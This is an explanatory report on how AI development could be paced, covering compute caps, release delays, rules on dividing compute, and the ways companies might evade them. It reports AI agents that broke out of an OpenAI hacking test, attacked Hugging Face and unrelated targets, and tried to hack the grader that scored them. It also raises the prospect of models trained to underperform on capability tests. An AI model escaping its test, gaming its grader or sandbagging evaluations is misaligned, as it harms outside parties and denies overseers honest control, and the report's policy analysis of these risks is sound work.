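# What regulating the pace of AI development could mean in practice: compute caps, release timing and limits on research

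## What a rule on the pace of AI would have to specify

Pace regulation is any rule whose purpose is to delay the date at which companies build or release artificial intelligence (AI) of a given capability. For several years its supporters were mostly campaigners and a small group of researchers. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, came out in favour of some version of it, as did more than a thousand employees of the companies it would apply to. They agree much less on what such a rule would contain. An inspector can check how many chips a company ran last month, or whether a certain model was in use before a certain date, but not whether the company is "going slower". Much of the argument over pace regulation is about which of these checkable things comes closest to what people worry about.

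### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes an enormous number of specialised chips running together in data centres, and developers call the computing power of these chips "compute". Researchers use some of it to test new training methods and data mixes on small models, and they keep what works. The company then dedicates a large block of chips to pretraining, in which the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict text and other material from very large datasets. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), and the largest runs take more than 10^25.

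Further training turns the result into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A company can stop one kind of training without stopping all of it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

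The company's own staff usually get the model first, which is called internal deployment. This matters more than it used to because staff now use models to do AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) divides the compute used for AI research among training, experiments and running AIs. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI says its agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works. When AI systems build better successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement, or full recursive self-improvement if humans take no part.

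Release is the last stage, and it takes work of its own. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists what a company has to do first: build classifiers that catch misuse, design the user interface, secure the copies that cloud partners will run, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model on skills the company's own researchers never needed, such as slide design.

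A rule could apply at any of these stages.

| Stage | What the company does | What a rule could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys or rents chips and data-centre space | The supply of compute |
| Experiments | Tests methods on small models | Compute for research, or the research itself |
| Pretraining | Trains a new model on large datasets | The size or starting date of the run |
| Further training | Shapes skills and behaviour | Compute, or the ability the model may reach |
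| Internal deployment | Uses the model for its own work | Which models may help build the next one |
| Release | Gives customers access | The date and conditions of access |

### The parts of a rule

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, sorted pacing proposals under five headings in its August 2026 paper. The first is the target, meaning what the rule acts on. The targets listed are measured capability, how a company divides its compute, the total supply of compute, risk assessment results, the use of AI to automate AI research, human researchers, public deployments, and the incentive to do research (which falls if a company must publish everything it finds).

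The incentive, in the paper's terms, is the form the pressure takes. A government can set a percentage, set an absolute limit, tax or subsidise, or draw a hard line. The authority is whoever backs the rule. The paper assumes this is the US federal government, but suggests that agreements between companies or state governments might be enough for some proposals, and would prefer an international arrangement. The auditor could be a private body certified by the government, like the firms that classify ships, or a public agency, people from rival companies, or whistleblowers. The rule would also have to specify the auditor's access. At the lowest level, the auditor reads what the company has published. With more access, the auditor could have the company answer set questions or run benchmarks, see its systems as an employee would, or work inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Devices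 on the network cables could also measure directly how the company uses its compute.

In the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, the government could pause AI development temporarily by ordering every frontier company to spend 100% of its compute on serving outside customers. The rule's target is the division of compute, the incentive is a percentage minimum, and the authority is the federal government. Auditors with deep access would confirm that the companies use their chips only to answer customers' requests. The group thinks the government could impose something like this with almost no preparation, because nobody would have to decide whether a given model is dangerous.

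Most of these targets are proxies for the real concern. Compute is the easiest to count, but Rodriguez compares a compute ceiling to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works only until someone builds a more efficient engine. Risk is much closer to the real concern but much harder to measure. The AI Futures Project concedes that a regime based on risk assessments would depend on the assessor's judgment, and that there would be no way to prove the assessor was biased.

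### What counts as pacing

The AI Futures Project defines pacing the frontier as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction. This focus on timing separates pace regulation from ordinary safety rules, most of which don't restrict when a model is developed. For example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A company could meet all these requirements and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also distinguished the two kinds of rule when he outlined possible legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier,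 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and then, as separate principles, pacing itself and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Some rules are borderline cases of pace regulation. Rodriguez describes safety checkpoints, under which a company whose model shows a dangerous ability must prove it can control the model before making it more powerful. A company with its proof ready would lose hardly any time, while one without it might wait years. Such a rule sets no speed and limits pace only when a company fails to provide the proof, but it belongs with pace regulation because it then stops the company from making the model more powerful at all.

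Whether pacing can include a halt is less settled. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in the second essay he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, puts a temporary pause first among its pacing options, as a stopgap until a more refined measure is ready. Both exclude a permanent end to development, and neither proposal would withdraw the products people already have. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, ChatGPT would keep working exactly as it does now.

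### Whether a delayed release slows anything down

People disagree on whether pacing AI development includes holding back a finished model. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, counted the White House's plan to vet frontier models before wide release among the structures that would effectively slow the field. When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), described the decision as the latest in the company's effort to slow the technology's advance.

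The opposing view is that a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build a better one. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that governments must restrict "development, not deployment". Patel suggests that withholding models could even speed up development, because a public release takes effort away from research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable models, and that one option under debate is to keep future models for internal use only. Progress would then continue inside the companies without customers seeing it.

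Amadori and Patel have the stronger argument, at least where the worry is loss of control. A release rule changes when outsiders get a model but leaves the company free to make a stronger one. It can still affect rivals indirectly, because distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs, requires access to those outputs. The GPT-6.1 case is also mixed, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. That pause affected how soon a more capable system would exist much more than the missed release date did.

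### How the demand arose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter specified a duration and a threshold, but not how to measure power. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company within months. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, and he likens studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

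Amodei writes that he changed his mind because of the growing share of AI research that AI performs and an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability when its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By Amodei's account, the agents behaved like a fanatical collective. They attacked targets that they hadn't been given and that were unrelated to their task, some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. He grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable and no better behaved swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is also relevant to the dispute over release dates, because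 the agents ran on an internal model and no rule about public release would have stopped them.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

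Amodei's September 12 essay replaced the general request with three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance can be verified. Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). The first step provides for inspection but does not itself slow development, and the speed limits it would help verify had not yet been written.

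### The complaint that nobody said how

Critics noticed the gap in July. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and "slightly vague". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a Center for American Progress report broadly sympathetic to the signatories, noted that they had left the mechanisms undefined. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to the word "pace" as a way to avoid saying "stop".

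The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and defended the omission. He argued that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and had not called for a slowdown now, and that naming particular interventions would have been a serious mistake. People who disagree about when to act, or whether action will ever be needed, could therefore sign the same letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed it, did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would become necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for carrying one out.

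This is a fair defence of an open letter, but it does not help a legislator, who cannot enact a request for tools. The premise that the tools are missing is also open to doubt. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the means to pace "frontier-wide progress". About a week later the AI Futures Project replied, in effect, that the US government could already pace American companies, and that preparation would only make this cheaper and more effective. The two claims are compatible if the missing tools are mainly international ones. Even so, they suggest that the letter was vague more to build a coalition than because nobody had any ideas.

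### Questions for every proposal

A legislator assessing a proposal would first want to know what it counts. It could count FLOP, months, percentages of compute or benchmark scores, and companies can game all of these to some degree. For instance, the AI Futures Project expects that a company facing a limit on measured capability might train its models to underperform on tests.

A rule would also have to specify who outside the company can check compliance, because a delay that only the company can observe cannot serve as compliance. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and nobody outside would see the run begin, though its writer believes that something did move.

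Someone must also have the power to enforce the rule. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop when a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, describes options ranging from public pressure alone to an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose findings bind all of them, and a legal duty. Agreements between competitors raise antitrust problems, and a legal duty requires legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks, even of the milder requirements, who audits the reports, who decides whether they are good enough, and how the rule would be enforced.

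Every limit leaves some work unrestricted. Under the 100% rule described above, a company could still generate training data and store it for later, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. *We're not ready*, an essay from the earlier debate about pausing, considers a ban on large training runs that would leave companies free to improve their algorithms, refine existing models and buy more hardware.

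A rule also has to specify what ends the limit, which is the question people most often forget. The limit might end on a set date, as in 2023, or when safety is proven, or in response to a rival's behaviour. The AI Futures Project, for example, would let the United States loosen its limits if China sped up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. Whatever the condition, *We're not ready* warns that if companies spend the interval stockpiling chips and better algorithms, progress after a ban could be much faster than if there had been no ban.

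## A cap on the size of training runs

A compute cap forbids any training run above a stated number of operations. Anyone who knows how many chips a company will use, how fast they are and how long they will run can estimate a run's total before training starts, whereas nobody can estimate the finished model's abilities that early. Governments already have rules based on the size of training runs, but these set thresholds rather than caps, so a company that crosses one takes on duties but can continue.

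The fullest proposal for a real cap comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty article by article, with their reasons alongside. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers can do it safely, which they expect could take decades.

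### Limits and inspections in the draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would handle the details. The restrictions on a developer would depend on how many operations its training run takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer must declare it, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
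| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

In the monitored band, the developer would submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities partway through. If models from this band kept getting better at the same size, the technical body would know that someone was still improving the algorithms, and it could lower the limits. Its director could lower them immediately for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree.

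The draft sets a separate limit for older models because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no treaty could stop people from using them. But large modifications take many chips, which inspectors can look for. The draft also allows exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of which could go above 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

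Inspectors can enforce the cap only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring all such clusters into declared sites and register the type, number and location of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, with inspectors present. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

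The 16-chip threshold follows from the FLOP limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the threshold could therefore reach the monitored range, but would need years to reach the prohibited one. Few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident, since 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The researchers think intelligence services can probably locate hidden sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

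### Why 10^24

The researchers would rather limit capability, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, supports limiting training compute, measured in FLOP, because it roughly tracks capability, outsiders can verify it by monitoring chips, and it rises with the cost of the run.

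The choice of 10^24 is much less scientific. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI calls its number a gamble that 10^24 is too few with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that it is sensible to brake. The limit is a little below the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, and a run at the limit costs around a million dollars. MIRI set the limit lower partly because it expected algorithms to improve during the one or two years the agreement would take to come into force.

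Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty shows that states can agree on a numerical limit. A compute cap is weaker because it limits the computation used to train a model, not the model's capabilities, while the treaty limited the size of the explosion itself. The capabilities that a given amount of computation can produce also change every year.

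A cap at 10^24 FLOP would also halt frontier training, because frontier runs are already far larger. To slow development without stopping it, a government would have to set the cap above the current frontier and raise it on a schedule. The cap would work the same way, but inspectors would need to watch only the biggest sites.

### The layered alternative

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". The MIRI draft depends first on inspectors, whereas this proposal combines three layers of control that support one another. Chips would carry built-in FLOP ceilings or need a licence to keep running. A global registry would follow each chip from factory to user, and sellers would have to check who their customers are. Export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reach the market. The paper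 acknowledges that the hardware controls in particular are not ready for use.

Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite than MIRI about the number, mentioning 10^25 FLOP as the kind of initial ceiling that regulatory proposals cite. Their main addition is an expert panel that would meet regularly and revise the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. They don't trust capability tests to trigger a pause, because a test can miss a danger nobody thought of, but they think a broad set of tests is good enough to recalibrate a FLOP limit. This procedure has a built-in delay, because the panel would lower the limit only after somebody had shown that the old one was too high, and by then other developers could be using the same method.

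### Thresholds already in force

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was "the first living example of a compute threshold", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model above that figure is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and can update the figure without a full vote of Parliament.

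California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the law with other state bills and with European and voluntary rules up to June 2026. Its paper, *Toward a Federal Framework*, finds four duties in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. The main change in 2026 was to the duties. Illinois approved a bill that makes outside audits mandatory, a requirement that California and New York had dropped from their final texts. None of these duties limits how large a model a company may train.

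The MIRI cap is thus ten times lower than the European threshold and a hundred times lower than the Californian one, and it bans training runs above the limit, whereas the two thresholds only trigger regulation. Compute may well be a good enough proxy for deciding whom to inspect but too crude for deciding what to ban, because wrongly banning a model does more harm than wrongly regulating it. The developer of a harmless model above a regulatory threshold has to do some unnecessary paperwork, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the European threshold. A cap would prevent a harmless model above the limit from being built at all.

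### How better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a frontier model took 5×10^26 FLOP, an estimate because companies seldom publish the figure. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times lower. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer who obeys the cap will match that model after ln 500 / ln g years. This takes about 5.7 years if g is 3, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and about 3.5 years if g is 6.

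Efficiency would keep improving while the treaty was being negotiated. If negotiations took two years and efficiency grew sixfold each year, the gap to that same model would have shrunk from 500 to about 14 when the cap came into force, leaving about a year and a half before it closed.

A regulator could respond by lowering the cap every year, but it would soon become impractically low. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, holding capability steady for five years means reducing the cap from 10^24 FLOP to about 4×10^21, which is below the threshold where monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in three days. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to shrink, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognize that this would lead to surveillance of ordinary people's computers. They reject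 that outcome and cite it as a main reason why their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

How long a cap lasts therefore depends heavily on g, and nobody knows g well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. To estimate efficiency gains, they also had to measure how much extra compute raises capability when the training recipe stays the same, and they had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families implied efficiency gains of 4 and 5 times a year, and the third implied 20. The central estimate is 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

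Other estimates vary too widely to settle the matter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a research group that tracks AI trends, found published estimates from about 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but he warns that his guess could change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.

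The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The older ones cover pretraining, while MIRI's high figure also includes later training and measures how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing capability. This kind of catching up weakens a cap, so the high figure is relevant. It is still probably too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the benchmarks that such estimates rely on.

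| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 5×10^26 run | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.0 | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 3 times | 5.7 | Scher and colleagues |
| 6 times | 3.5 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate |
| 10 times | 2.7 | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 50 times | 1.6 | High end of Epoch AI's range |

Ho and colleagues' work can also be used to estimate the effect of a milder cap that froze training runs at their present size. On their scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They calculate that with training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, the freeze would remove a little less than half of annual progress, but across the range it could remove most of it or hardly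 any.

### Whether a cap would slow the erosion

These calculations assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under a cap. Progress might slow, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. The benefits of some methods appear only in large experiments, and a cap would rule out the largest of these.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), in which a group at MIT tried to explain an earlier finding that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for a factor of less than 10. Adding innovations they had not tested themselves brought the total to less than 100. Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save proportionally more compute as training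 runs get bigger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Two such changes made up 88% of the gains the group could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from applying a few old ones at ever larger scale. A cap would stop that progress, so the 5.7 and 3.5 years in the example would be too short.

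However, the finding supports a cap at 10^24 FLOP less than it first appears to. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from small experiments to about 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap, so developers would keep all the gains the study describes and lose only those that appear at larger scales. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower. It also notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A company can clean, buy or generate data without a large training run.

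A cap on the size of each run also doesn't limit the number of runs. The compute for one 5×10^26 run would be enough for 500 runs at the cap, or 50,000 at the monitoring threshold. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by counting a large search over training settings as a single run. Separate small experiments would still need no approval, and only the research restrictions would limit them.

### Getting more from the same count

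Caputo argued in January 2025 that nearly every law on frontier AI assumed that capability comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work on a problem at length before they answer. He was right about the new source of progress, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. But pretraining continues, and Anthropic still plans its year around the next large run.

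The objection is easier to answer for reinforcement learning, because it is also training. The MIRI draft and SB 53 both count the compute it uses. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and Caputo thinks that phrase has to be stretched considerably to cover reasoning models.

Inference is harder to cap this way, because letting a finished model think for longer, or running ten thousand copies of it at once, adds nothing to the training count. Scher and colleagues accept that a cap on training is enough only while existing models can't do serious harm or automate AI research just by running. In August 2025 they judged that models did not obviously have such abilities. OpenAI's more recent claims about how much work its agents do suggest that this is changing. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so if those claims are right, it would leave a growing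 part of AI research outside the cap.

Developers might also split a run between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that spreads 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres. It is unclear how well this will work at large scale, but even modest progress would force inspectors to watch many smaller sites. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so splitting a run would not make it legal, but inspectors would still have to detect it. Eight hidden clusters of 16 chips, worth about $4 million in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months if they lost no efficiency by working at a distance, though they would lose some, perhaps a lot. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small.

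Distillation takes even less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case in which a small model kept 97% of a larger one's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Since older models would stay in use, a developer could train a new model on their answers and stay far below the cap. This matters more if the rule is meant to prevent misuse than if it is meant to delay superintelligence, because copying a model spreads an existing ability to more people but does little to bring superintelligence closer. Training on generated data can sometimes do more than copy existing abilities. Inspectors could keep such methods off the approved list in the monitored band, but nobody would be checking training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

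The last dispute is about how to count operations. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that these operations should count for less. The draft prevents this by counting either the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A rule would still have to specify whether to count the compute that generated the training data, and whether several rounds of further training on an old model add up or each get their own allowance of 10^23 operations. The unit can also cause confusion. CSIS describes the FLOP thresholds in state bills as operations per second, which measures the speed of a machine rather than the size of a training run. Biden's order used both measures, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for data centres.

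### Precise, but aimed at the wrong thing?

Disputes over how to count operations are the least serious of these problems. The limits are at least a factor of ten apart, so it rarely matters whether a run took 2×10^24 or 3×10^24 operations, and lawyers can settle most of the definitions in an annex. This makes a compute cap precise compared with other ways of regulating the pace of AI development.

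For a year or two, a cap on the size of training runs could reliably stop companies from training models much larger than today's, which would help a government that wanted time to prepare something better. In the long term, a fixed number is a poor way to limit what AI can do, and it becomes less effective at a rate that nobody can state to within a factor of five. A legislator who adopted a cap would be wise to require a review within 18 months, because on the fastest estimates in the table it would stop working soon afterwards. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which avoid this problem but don't give companies a number they know before training starts.

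MIRI answers that nobody should use the cap alone, which is a fair description of its own proposal. The draft holds up for longer because it also restricts research and requires chip inspections, but its rules become vague in these parts. An inspector can check whether a run passed 10^24 operations far more easily than whether a researcher's idea would "materially advance toward ASI", the draft's test for research. The longer the cap has to last, the more the agreement depends on that judgment about research.

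## Rules on how companies divide their computing power

A cap on training runs leaves a company free to use its chips for anything else, including thousands of small experiments and AI agents that do research. A rule on how companies divide their compute covers training runs and these other uses together. The government sets the share of a company's chips that must go to other work, and the company can use only the rest to make its models more capable.

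The AI Futures Project suggested numbers for such a rule in August 2026. Frontier companies would use at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. They could also donate the safety share to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for training new models, experiments and running the AIs that help with research. Either minimum could slow development by itself if the government set it high enough, but the group prefers the combination because it lets companies keep earning money and gives safety researchers the compute that some of their work needs.

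The percentages are examples. Regulators would measure what the companies' models, including internal ones, can do and adjust the minimums. The group is most confident about imposing the rule around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030.

### How far companies are from these shares

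Anthropic's division of compute is the easiest to see because the company had to publish a prospectus before its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware calculated the split for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

| Use of compute | Anthropic's spending, first half of 2026 | Proposed rule |
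|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | At most 27% | At least 70% |
| Free users | At most about 7% | Not specified |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 66% | At least 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research |

On that budget, the rule would have raised spending on customers from $2.4 billion to about $6.3 billion and left less than $500 million for capability research. The size of the cut is uncertain because the 66% includes safety research and ordinary internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

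Other companies disclose even less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that almost no law requires companies to publish how they divide their compute. It wants them to publish this voluntarily but advises against a legal mandate. If disclosure were voluntary, a government could hardly enforce a 70% minimum, because it would first have to know each company's share.

Anthropic could probably cope with the customer minimum better than the table suggests. It says its customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could sell at least some of the extra inference, perhaps at lower prices. A company with few customers would be much worse off. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked how the rule would apply to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that does research without selling products. Under the proposed shares, every chip used for capability research requires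 14 others serving customers and five doing published safety research. A start-up with no customers could therefore do no capability research, while its largest competitors continued theirs at a reduced rate. An exemption for small companies would help, but it would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and aims directly for superintelligence.

A company with too few customers might give inference away to meet the minimum. This would be expensive, but it would not defeat the rule, because a chip serving users is unavailable for research whether or not those users pay. A legislator could therefore count free use toward the minimum without weakening the limit on research.

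### Why a 100% minimum is a pause

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and research agents all need chips. If a company must reserve 100% of its compute for serving customers, it has none left for these, and chips that customers don't need must sit idle. Staff can still think of better training methods but can't test them on the company's machines.

Safety researchers would lose their compute as well. The AI Futures Project would like to keep some for them if possible, but the government would then have to decide what counts as safety research, and the rule would take longer to impose.

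### Evasions

Work for customers can become capability research if a customer cooperates. In the AI Futures Project's example, an outside firm uses an AI company's chips as a customer to generate synthetic data, or to run the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs, then sends the company the filtered and graded results as new training material. The company could also train on logs of its ordinary customers' activity. The group therefore wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

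The group offers no specific remedy for stockpiled data or more efficient inference, two loopholes that remain even under the 100% rule. Efficient inference also matters under the 70% rule. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run a model, twice as many research agents can run on the remaining 5%. Such gains are common. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency.

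It is also unclear whether the promises about data would stop two frontier companies from buying each other's research agents. Each would be serving an outside customer, and each could do much more research than 5% of its own chips allows. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting what a developer buys from outside providers along with what it runs itself, and treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which would close this gap.

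### What to count

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for a simpler task, adding up the compute used to develop a single model, and even that has no settled method. They found only two sets of public guidelines, one from an industry body and a draft from the European Commission. The two differ on whether the count for a distilled model should include the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. The difference can be large. The widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, for example, leaves out the cost of training R1, from which DeepSeek partly distilled V3.

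An allocation rule avoids some of these disputes because all basic research comes out of the same 5%, so nobody has to decide which model a piece of it belongs to. But inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for as well as how many are in use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud providers could report to regulators, separates measuring how much compute a customer uses from classifying what the customer uses it for. Measurement is enough to show that a company stayed below a cap, since no single training run can be larger than the total, but checking a 70% minimum also requires classification.

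The unit used to measure computing power also matters. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so 70% of its spending, 70% of its chip-hours and 70% of its operations could be quite different amounts of work. If the rule counted chips, a company could use its oldest ones to serve customers and keep the newest for research. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because developers can shift work to look small on one of them. A regulator could similarly require a company to meet the minimum on both measures. An accounting standard could fix this problem, but someone has to write it before the percentages mean much.

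### Publication in place of judgment

The 25% for safety research raises a harder problem, because much AI research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The company understands its own research better than the regulator does and has a strong incentive to count it as safety work.

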